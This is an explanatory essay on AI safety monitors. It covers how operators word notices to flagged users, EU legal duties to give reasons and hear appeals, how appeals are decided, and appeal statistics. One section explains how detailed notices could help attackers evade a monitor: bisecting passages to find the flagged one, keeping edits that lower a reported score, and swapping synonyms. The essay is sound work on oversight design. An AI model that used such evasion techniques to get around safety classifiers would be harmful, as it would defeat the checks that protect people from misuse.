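> We have limited your account because of activity that may violate our policies. Please review our terms of use.

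A specific one might read:

> On 14 November we turned off help with security topics on your account until 28 November. Our usage policy (section 3.2) does not allow instructions for attacking a system without its owner's permission. In your conversation of 13 November, you pasted working exploit code and asked for the commands to run it on a server. We found nothing to show that the server was yours or that you had permission. An automated system selected the conversation, and a member of staff read it and made the decision. If we have this wrong, you can reply to this message by 14 December and tell us whose server it was. A different member of staff will look again.

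And an over-detailed one:

> Your conversation scored 2.2, above the threshold of 1.5. Compared with the typical allowed security conversation, direct instructions added 1.05 to the score, the unnamed remainder 0.30, exploit code 0.20, and security vocabulary 0.05. The score would have dropped to the threshold if the direct-instructions value had been 0.53 instead of 1.0.

A student who gets the vague notice has to guess which conversation prompted it. The specific notice includes the fact the decision depended on, so the student can respond to it, perhaps by explaining that the server was a virtual machine on their own laptop.

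The over-detailed notice is correct, but the student can't dispute any of it because nobody outside the company knows what value "direct instructions" should have. It also leaves out the reviewer's reason, which was who owns the server, because no feature measured that. An attacker would learn more from this notice than from either of the other two.

### What AI companies tell flagged users

OpenAI publishes the wording of its notices. While an extra check runs on GPT-5.6, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer, and can choose to retry on a faster but less capable model. If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Some older versions display "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". These messages describe what is happening but don't identify the passage or rule behind the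 flag.

OpenAI's help page supplies some of the missing information, explaining that the notices come from automated systems and that seeing one doesn't in itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. The trigger can be the current request or response, or a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that the systems flagged as potentially risky. In the second case, the systems may check every request from the account, whatever its subject. A user who gets the notice while asking for a recipe can't tell from it that last week's security questions triggered it.

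The page advises people with a permitted request to try again with a narrower scope, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. It warns that rewording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. Giving a response a thumbs-down doesn't lift the account-level checks. Someone whose harmless requests keep getting blocked can contact support with the exact message, the time and the request ID, which should help staff find the decision.

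OpenAI treats companies that build products on its models differently, as its *Cybersecurity checks* explains. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy" and OpenAI may temporarily suspend access. If the developer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's activity may cause its whole organisation to lose access. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only that person, after human review and warnings. The developer can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. But the error goes to the developer's software, so the person whose request caused it learns only what the developer chooses to pass on.

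Early in 2026, some flagged users got no notice that they recognised. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, and according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity capability. Its safeguards sent suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Within days, a fault made the system flag some users wrongly. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer describes noticing on 12 February that the model had become much slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The switch later happened again, although the customer had verified their identity with OpenAI.

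The post doesn't establish whether the fault or the ordinary classifier was responsible, and the customer couldn't find out either. Without the logs, they would have had only a suspicion to complain about. By April, a switch to GPT-5.2 produced a notice in the product as well as a log entry, as Vaughan explains in the developer guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). On GPT-5.6, the retry button switches models only if the user selects it.

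As described earlier, Anthropic also shows a notice and labels the reply when Claude switches to a weaker model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives a more general account of its enforcement from May to December 2025. It describes classifiers made from Claude models that each look for one type of harm, and confirms that the company acts against accounts that break its rules. A report like this helps the public understand the system, but it can't replace a notice because it contains nothing about individual cases. It also leaves out the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic says fall outside the Digital Services Act.

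### What European law requires

Operators in the European Union may owe a flagged person reasons under any of these rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What the operator owes |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms | A statement of reasons, without the user having to ask |
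| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone | On request, meaningful information about the logic involved |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

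Article 17 comes closest to prescribing the specific notice above. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the statement of reasons helps users understand and potentially challenge a decision. Under the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the provider must give the facts and circumstances it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and the available means of redress. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether it used automated means to detect the content or take the decision. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil liberties group, argued in a complaint against Facebook that the statement must identify the specific content and enable the user to understand the key facts. That is an advocate's reading, but the vague notice would probably fail even a much more lenient one. Online platforms' statements also go into a public database run by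 the Commission (*Trading nuance for scale?*, 2025).

It is unclear whether Article 17 covers AI companies. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. A conversation that a user publishes through a chatbot company's site fits this description fairly easily, but it is debatable whether a private exchange with a model does. On a narrow reading, a company may owe no statement of reasons for most of its monitor's flags.

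The GDPR applies to a much wider range of companies but to fewer decisions. The EU's highest court considered how much disclosure it requires in a dispute over an Austrian mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied also suggested that the customer's credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by an Austrian court recommended disclosing the formula, the customer's data, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

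In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The over-detailed notice would therefore be a poor answer under the GDPR too. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. This kind of counterfactual explanation works better for an income than for the wording of a message.

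Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold more. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. It also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

The ruling matters for a monitor mainly when software restricts an account by itself. Blocking a single reply is unlikely to have a "similarly significant" effect, but losing an account needed for work might. A case can fall outside these rules if a reviewer makes the decision, but perhaps not if the reviewer almost always follows the monitor. The same court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, also about credit, that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

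The AI Act's right to an explanation avoids that problem because it covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system as well as fully automated ones. Article 86, which sets out the right, applies from 2 August 2026, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU amended the Act shortly before that date, but the amendment does not appear to delay Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the main obligations in Chapter III for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that only that chapter is delayed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the eleven changes recorded in *Digital Omnibus on AI* amends it.

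The right therefore seems to have applied since August. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the delayed part of Chapter III. A company could argue that no system listed in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right covers no systems before then.

Either way, Article 86 will seldom help someone flagged by a chatbot's monitor. The listed high-risk uses include recruitment, education and credit scoring. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) concludes that an assistant for everyday drafting and summarising is not high-risk, though Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, promoted the guide. The amendment did not change the GDPR. White & Case reported in the summer that the Commission's separate proposals to change it were still under negotiation.

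### Whether precise reasons teach evasion

Operators have a serious reason to disclose less than a harmless user would like. Attackers also get notices, and a precise explanation of a flag shows them what to change to avoid another one.

How much a detailed notice helps attackers depends on what they could find out anyway. They already know from the block that the message failed. If one of 16 passages caused it, an attacker can find that passage in four attempts by resubmitting half of them, seeing whether the block returns, and halving again until only one is left. A notice that names the passage saves the attacker only a few minutes if failed attempts have no penalty, but it may save several accounts if the attacker loses one with each failure.

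Including the monitor's score in a notice gives an attacker more information than reporting only the block. An attacker who sees only blocks can't tell whether a small edit helped unless it gets the message through. If the notices report scores of 2.2, then 2.0, then 1.7, the attacker can keep every edit that lowers the score and drop the rest.

Lenders face a milder version of the problem. An applicant who knows that card use counts can pay down a balance just before applying and borrow again afterwards. But that takes money, the figures come from a credit bureau, and lower debt may actually make the applicant a safer borrower. A user flagged by a monitor can replace "exploit" with "use" in a second, and the request is just as dangerous as before. US lenders have named factors for about fifty years without having to reveal their weights, so lenders can name factors and keep the weights secret,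 at least where the factors are hard to fake. The Dun & Bradstreet case doesn't settle the matter for monitors either, because the firm's objection concerned trade secrets, not evasion.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game. An organisation publishes its rule, and each person then changes their features if passing is worth more to them than the effort of changing. An organisation that expects this can set its rule to allow for it. Suppose passing a monitor is worth 2 units of effort to an attacker, and lowering the score by one point takes 4. Attackers will then lower their scores by up to half a point, so with a threshold of 1.5, those who start at up to 2.0 will get through. The operator can catch them by moving the threshold to 1.0, but harmless users who score between 1.0 and 1.5 must then change their wording too, or the monitor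 will flag them. If a synonym lowers the score with almost no effort, no reasonable threshold will work.

Keeping the rule secret can also lead the organisation to make more errors than publishing it would. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen when people have to guess at the hidden rule and adapt to their guess. The result is for settings such as lending, where many of those adapting deserve to pass, so it applies less to a determined attacker than to the student.

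Article 17 of the Digital Services Act exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam), so services don't have to explain their filters to spammers. It has no matching exemption for suspected cyber misuse.

The simplest way to limit what attackers learn without resorting to the vague notice is to disclose the rule and the user's own content but not the scores, weights or threshold. An attacker who receives the specific notice above learns that the company objects to pasting exploit code and asking how to run it on someone else's server. The published policy already implies this, and OpenAI's public advice to leave out unnecessary exploit details reveals about as much. Naming the passage still helps someone testing the monitor a little, so an operator that suspects testing might name only the conversation.

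Operators could also give fuller reasons to people they have verified. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme approves people or organisations for security work, and those it approves have more to lose by probing the monitor. The programme only gives them easier access, but the operator could use the same vetting to decide who gets fuller reasons. This wouldn't help a student who can't get verified.

For the most sensitive details, the operator could follow the Court's procedure for trade secrets. It could give the score, the contributions, the reference case and the unnamed remainder to an independent reviewer, who would decide what to pass on. A reviewer who can also run tests on the monitor may discover that a concept has the wrong name or that the remainder caused the flag. But the reviewer can't discover that the server belonged to the student. The operator still has to ask about ownership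 in the student's notice, because only the student can answer.

### How notices affect the people who receive them

The most relevant evidence on users' later conduct comes from social media. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break a community's rules. Users who were given an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for anyone who has to send many notices. But the study was observational, and moderators chose when to explain, so the users who got explanations may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

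If people set off fewer flags after receiving specific notices, a monitor's operator would also have trouble telling why. Harmless users may have learned the rule, or attackers may have learned to avoid the monitor. To find out, the operator could have reviewers read a sample of those people's later unflagged conversations.

Explanations also seem to make removals feel fairer. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. More than a third didn't understand why the post was removed. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to think the removal was fair.

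The form of the explanation may matter less. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) asked people to judge the fairness of hypothetical automated decisions with different styles of explanation. The style affected their judgments mainly when the same person saw several. Someone with a flagged account usually sees only one, so an operator probably can't make a decision seem much fairer by switching from contributions to counterfactuals.

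An operator should not judge its notices by how few people object, because a notice can persuade a harmless user that a wrong flag was right. FinRegLab found that lenders value clear reasons partly as a way to manage the volume of complaints, and a monitor's operator might be tempted to treat fewer objections as a sign of a better notice. Suppose reviewers act against 81 harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones, as in the earlier example. With a vague notice, 20 users from each group object. With a specific notice, 35 of the harmless users and 15 of the others object. Total objections rise from 40 to 50, but the specific notice is much better because 15 more wronged users object and 5 fewer of the others do.

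## Deciding an appeal

The student who lost help with security topics for two weeks replies to the notice, saying that the server was a virtual machine on their own laptop. A second reviewer must decide whether that justifies lifting the restriction. The decision depends on what the operator counts as a mistake and what evidence can prove one.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, hold decision makers to their own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Neither can observe the fact it cares about, so it estimates a probability from things it can measure and acts if the probability passes a threshold. The decision can then be wrong about the person, or it can be wrong about what the measurements justify. It can also be right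 while the model makes mistakes on similar cases. They arrange these possibilities in four levels, from the strongest ground for an appeal to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | For a safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person | The flagged conversation was harmless |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't what the features justify at the chosen threshold | Conversations with these features are harmful too rarely to deserve a flag |
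| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | The monitor flags or allows a similar conversation when it shouldn't |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | The monitor gives a similar conversation a 90% chance of harm when the true chance is 55% |

Only the top two levels justify a reversal, in their view, because nearly every model makes errors somewhere.

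The difference between those two levels is especially large for a safety monitor. An operator that sets its threshold as cautiously as Anthropic did for Fable 5 accepts some wrong flags in advance. The monitor could apply such a threshold correctly and still be wrong about the student. If the second reviewer checked only whether the monitor had worked as designed, the student would lose the appeal. An operator might reasonably accept a low threshold for pausing one answer but not for closing an account, so the reviewer should apply a standard that suits the penalty.

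### What an odd explanation proves

People often expect explanations to help with appeals, because an applicant who sees that the model did something silly can argue that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examined this idea for three kinds of explanation, pairing each with a common-sense rule.

A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision. A decision tree trained on a public set of 1,000 German credit records, and allowed to grow without limit, refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. A model that accepts someone because they asked to borrow more has probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be either the refusal or the acceptance.

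An invented example, close to one of theirs, shows how the applicant can lose. A bank aims to approve only applicants with more than a 50% chance of repaying. One applicant's true chance is 20%, but the model estimates 40%, and the bank refuses the loan. A very similar applicant's true chance is 26%, but the model estimates 52%, and the bank approves the loan. The first applicant can truthfully complain that someone almost identical got a loan, but the bank was right to refuse the first applicant and should have refused the second too.

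LIME, which fits a small linear model around the case, gives weaker grounds. It might show that a higher income lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying. If income actually helps, as common sense suggests, and LIME's linear model fits closely enough, then some nearby estimate must be wrong. But every nearby decision could still be right, since a model that estimates 90% for someone whose true chance is 55% approves them correctly.

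Anchors is a tool that looks for a short rule that nearly always settles the model's decision in similar cases, such as refusing people who have certain types of current account and want a loan for longer than 31 months. An applicant may believe that good savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. If that belief is correct, the model must be wrong about some of the people whom both rules cover. (If the savings rule really does cover this applicant, the refusal is wrong, but then the savings rule proves it without any help from Anchors.)

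The same problem arises with the student's earlier question about the Equifax breach, which the monitor flagged when it used the word "exploit" but allowed when "use" replaced it. One of those decisions must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which, and an attacker who sent both versions could present the same evidence. The inconsistency is a good reason to reread the conversation, but not enough to reverse the flag without doing so.

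### Evidence that should reverse a flag

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a reversal: wrong information about the person, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that were missing from the model's input.

An appeal is easiest to decide when the refusal relied on wrong information. The applicant proves that a figure on file is incorrect, the lender reruns the model with the correct figure, and the result changes to an approval. The lender then has no reason to refuse unless it doubts its own model.

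The flagged text may be garbled by scanning, or may come from a web page that the model fetched. These errors are in the input, since an activation can't be mistyped the way a clerk might mistype an income. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing an account after asking ChatGPT to summarise and sort candidates' employment histories. The user offers job postings, recruitment records and proof of owning the company's domain. The post is unverified, but a reviewer could check the claim by opening the files and scoring the conversation again without the candidates' text.

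When an account has been compromised, the flag may be right about the conversation but wrong about who wrote it. Login records can provide evidence of this, such as a login from a new device in another country an hour before the flagged messages. The reviewer should then restore and secure the account, but shouldn't record the flag as a false positive, because a developer might later use a real attack as an example of harmless text.

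Disagreement among models takes longer to explain. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose an operator retrains its probe ten times, and seven of the ten flag a conversation. Whatever the right decision is, either the seven are wrong or the three are. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a lower limit:

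chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about this case ≥ the smaller of (share that flag it, share that don't)

The limit here is 30%. They want people to be told this figure for their own case. They also want the operator to draw the models at random without looking at the person's data, because otherwise an operator could keep retraining until the models agreed.

Disagreement among retrained probes is the weakest of the three grounds for a reversal. The smaller share of the votes can never exceed one half, so disagreement alone can't show that a flag is more likely wrong than right. At most, it shows that the flag was as likely to be wrong as right, which may be reason enough not to close someone's account but is hardly a reason to declare the conversation harmless. Agreement proves little too, because ten probes trained on the same mislabelled examples will probably make the same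 mistake. Once a person has read the conversation and decided on other grounds, the probes' votes matter much less. The theorem is general, and it seems to be unknown how often retrained safety probes disagree about a flag.

The most useful evidence in an appeal against a monitor's flag is information that was missing from the model's input, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces dated drafts and handwritten notes. Even if the accusation was reasonable given the submitted text, the drafts overrule it. The equivalent for a monitor is proof of authorised security work, such as a contract that names the systems a penetration tester may attack.

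They support this with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. The theorem assumes that the decision maker interprets both sets of evidence perfectly. They also acknowledge that their account assumes the two sides want the same thing. This fits lending better than security, where attackers also appeal and can forge contracts.

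How much a document should count therefore depends on how easily an attacker could produce it. Suppose the record leaves a reviewer thinking that harm is as likely as not, and take these invented figures:

| What happens on appeal | Share of harmless users for whom it would happen | Share of attackers | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states that the work was authorised | 90% | 80% | 47% |
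| The user sends a contract, and the client confirms it by phone | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| The reviewer asks for a contract and gets none | 40% | 98% | 71% |

The bare statement barely changes the estimate, and the confirmed contract nearly settles the matter. The last row could wrongly count against someone like the student, because a missing contract means almost nothing when students wouldn't have one anyway. The reviewer should instead ask for things a student would have, such as the exercise sheet or the virtual machine's settings. The conversation may also help. Commands aimed at a private network address would fit a virtual machine on the student's laptop, but they would also fit an attacker already inside an office network.

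### Letting people test their own guesses

Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactual explanations could help people contest decisions as well as improve their chances next time. Huang and Grote test that claim against different ways a decision can go wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that may be enough to demand a reversal. This holds even if a smaller change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have got them an interview. Huang and Grote argue that any counterfactual will do if it changes something the employer should not have considered. For a monitor, the equivalent might be flagging a question in Arabic that it passes in English.

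But the employer has to test the right change. A model might treat white applicants and men no better than others and still favour white men, so the employer has to test combinations of features too. Three suspect features give seven possibilities to test, including each feature alone, and ten give 1,023. A counterfactual may also need evidence from outside the model. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs because of poor results on personality tests. Behm could use a counterfactual about the test, but he would also have to show that his disorder affected his results and not his ability to do the work.

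Counterfactuals help less when a generally sound model doesn't fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Learning that the prediction depended on his diet would help him object only if he knew enough medicine to see why that mattered.

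Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find plain errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. If the bank told her what ratio it would have accepted, she could work out that hers is already lower and notice the error. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual, and it would be far easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

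Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. The person chooses the questions, so the institution can't select only harmless answers. A case worker who knows the model and the subject helps decide what to ask, perhaps starting with the most likely mistakes. Huang and Grote limit the number because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model, mainly so they can enter corrected facts.

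The two papers address largely different questions. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, and find that counterfactuals don't. Huang and Grote mostly ask what should start a review, and find that the right counterfactual can. Wachter and colleagues' claim therefore still holds for starting a review. It also holds for discrimination cases, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside because they involve ethics rather than accuracy. The claim is weakest for safety monitors, because a flagged user has no independent knowledge of how their text should have scored. A loan applicant, by contrast, knows their own income better than the lender does and can spot a false figure in a counterfactual.

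A monitor's operator also has to worry about questions from attackers. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish among only 32 possibilities, but someone with a thousand accounts could ask 5,000 questions. In a safer version, the user would suggest what went wrong ("I think it was the attached practice exam") and the reviewer would run the test. The user would learn whether the suggestion changed the decision on the appeal, but wouldn't see any scores.

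### What a refused borrower can dispute

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused credit applicants to reasons, but not to have anyone reconsider the application. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, they can dispute an error in the file that the lender relied on. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. The lender doesn't have to reverse its refusal after a correction, so the applicant usually has to apply again with the corrected file.

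The right matters because files are often wrong. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About a quarter found at least one error that might affect their credit score and were encouraged to dispute it. Roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change. The scores of 13% of all participants changed, and about 5% improved enough to move into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The figures are old, and a bureau that changes an entry hasn't necessarily accepted everything the consumer said.

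Credit disputes work because the parties argue about facts they can check, such as whether a payment arrived in March. A monitor's operator can let users dispute some facts in the same way, including who was logged in and which file the text came from. But correcting the record can't help if the user and the operator agree on what the conversation said and disagree about its purpose. A flagged user needs a person with the authority to change the decision itself, which refused borrowers don't have.

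### The European right to a second look

Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to providing that. It gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision when a company makes a significant, purely automated decision about them that the law allows under a contract or with their consent. The company normally has a month to respond to a request. The article doesn't describe what the human reviewer must look at or what should change their mind.

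Freiesleben and colleagues try to fill that gap. They read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit facts that the model lacked, which is a natural reading. They also argue that people may be entitled to try corrected inputs and to learn how far equally good models disagree. That last entitlement would go well beyond what the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Article 22(3), like the right to an explanation, may not help if a reviewer made the decision.

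The Digital Services Act also covers decisions made by people. Under Article 20, an online platform has to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes content or restricts an account. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and software can't make it alone. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent certified body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

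These two articles cover fewer services than the duty to give reasons, because they apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public as well as store it. Private conversations with a chatbot are therefore even less likely to qualify. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services it covers and confirms that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not list those decisions. A user may also struggle to find an outside body that would take the case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as the services whose decisions the body reviews.

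The right doesn't guarantee a good process either. The consultancy KPMG compared the audits that the Act requires and found that the rules on content moderation drew more negative opinions than any others, with complaint handling among the worst.

Both AI companies already offer appeals, although the law is still unsettled. Banned Anthropic users can log in to reach an appeal form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team, and they can usually still export their data. OpenAI users can appeal by email or through support, according to *Transparency & content moderation*, and the company "may reassess" in light of any information they add. Neither company commits to a deadline in describing its appeals, and Anthropic warns that a recent launch has made its replies slower than usual.

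### What the appeal figures reveal

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. The table combines its counts for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
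| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.5 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's account bans and the appeals against them both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The company's systems may have made more mistakes, reviewers may have become more willing to admit them, or one bad batch of bans may have produced most of the reversals. The counts include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or being created in an unsupported country, as well as for misuse, so many of these appeals may have nothing to do with a safety monitor.

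Social media platforms reverse a far larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that European users contested through internal complaints. These rates depend heavily on who appeals and on what reviewers recognise. None of them measures how often a company is wrong, so the difference doesn't show that platforms make more mistakes than Anthropic.

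Consider two invented companies that each ban 100,000 accounts, receive 3,500 appeals and reverse 350 of them:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 500 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 400 | 1,000 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| Wrong bans that reviewers recognise and reverse | 350 | 350 |
| Published reversal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of bans that were wrong | 0.5% | 20% |

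The second company is wrong 40 times as often, but most of its users give up, and its reviewers miss most of the mistakes that reach them. A better notice could raise its reversal rate by prompting more people with good cases to appeal, and someone reading the published figures might think the company had got worse.

Appeal figures may leave out some corrections. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had wrongly suspended some accounts, and it restored access without waiting for each user to appeal. Pulsetic, a service that tracks outages, dates the incident to 5 June in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella complained that the company was refusing appeals without explanation after a fault of this kind, and a reply confirmed a known issue. If reviewers did refuse appeals from people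 the company already knew it had suspended by mistake, those refusals would have made its decisions look more accurate.

To learn how often its flags are wrong, an operator has to check a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. The Federal Trade Commission's study did something similar by examining ordinary consumers' files instead of counting complaints. For a company with 11.4 million bans, carefully checking 400 chosen at random could reveal more about its error rate than all 42,000 reversals. If 10% of the 400 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, even with so many bans, because the precision depends on the size of the sample.

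The auditors should read each case without knowing whether the user appealed or what the first reviewer decided. They still won't be able to settle cases that depend on something only the user knows. Suppose they find 30 of the 400 bans clearly wrong and 330 clearly right, and can't settle the other 40. Then between 7.5% and 17.5% of the sampled bans were wrong, and the operator can narrow the range by contacting those 40 users.

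This gives the share of bans that are wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which needs a further step and a sample of flags instead of bans:

false-positive rate = share of flags found wrong × number of flags ÷ number of harmless cases

In the earlier example of a million conversations, an audit would find that 1,000 of the 1,090 flags, or about 92%, were wrong. Those 1,000 are 0.1% of the harmless conversations. When harm is this rare, the operator can use the total number of conversations in place of the number of harmless ones with little error. Sampling only the bans would miss wrong flags that reviewers dismissed or that blocked a reply without affecting an account.

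### A workable procedure

When the student's reply arrives, someone other than the first reviewer should take the case. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people are more likely to accept an AI system's authority if they can get an impartial second look, with published timelines and remedies that fix the rules as well as the outcome. The second reviewer probably can't be impartial if they report to the first. For a permanent closure, or a high-stakes case where the reviewers disagree, the operator could add a third person from outside the team. Someone who knows security work should handle security cases, since a generalist may not recognise a standard training exercise.

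The second reviewer should read the whole conversation, the rule the operator applied, and the student's reply with any evidence, then write down a provisional decision before opening the first reviewer's reasons and the monitor's output. Otherwise, a colleague's wrong verdict could mislead them as easily as the AI's wrong verdicts misled the phishing analysts. The contributions, the unnamed remainder and any retraining results can stay hidden until the reviewer clicks a button, because they matter mainly when the first decision relied on the score rather than on who owned the server.

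The reviewer then checks whatever the student disputes. That might mean looking at the login records, rescoring the conversation without an attached file, or running up to five tests the student suggests. If a missing fact would settle the case, the reviewer should ask for it before deciding, as long as the student could plausibly have it.

The operator also needs to set the standard of proof in advance. If it considers leaving a harmful user unrestricted four times as bad as restricting a harmless one, it should uphold the restriction when the chance of harm is above 20%. For a permanent closure, it might consider the two mistakes equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50%. With the invented figures above, the penetration tester with a confirmed contract would win under either standard. Someone with only an unsupported statement would lose under the 20% standard and narrowly win under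 the 50% standard.

Deadlines should depend on the penalty. The credit bureaus' 30 days would be too late for the student, whose restriction ends after 14. Two working days would be reasonable for a short restriction, and perhaps ten for a closed account. If the operator misses the deadline, it could restore access with extra checks unless a reviewer records a specific danger. The student should still be able to appeal after the restriction ends, because a flag left on the account may lead to closer checks later.

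At Anthropic's scale of 398,000 appeals in six months, this would take about 66,000 hours at ten minutes per appeal, or the full-time work of some 74 people. An operator could save time by sorting out the location and payment cases first, since those seldom require anyone to read a conversation. But it shouldn't let the monitor decide appeals against its own flags.

Finally, the reviewer records the decision, the time it took, the evidence that settled it and the kind of mistake, if there was one. A single "reversed" category would combine cases where the monitor misread a CV, an account was stolen, the first reviewer overlooked the practice exam, or nobody had asked for a tester's contract. Retraining the monitor could fix only the first of these problems.

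## Using explanations to find and fix faults in the monitor

One record of a misread CV gives a developer little to fix, because every monitor makes some mistakes. If thirty such records have something in common, the cause may be a shortcut, a feature that goes along with harm in the training data but doesn't make a case harmful. The monitor's overall accuracy may not reveal it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes to recognise 148 kinds of object in photographs. For the horse probe, for example, they collected photographs without a horse that it had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with those as its only examples of horses. Despite having no true examples, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. Their weights also resembled the normal probes' weights,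 which suggests that both relied on much the same shortcuts.

### From a set of errors to a hypothesis

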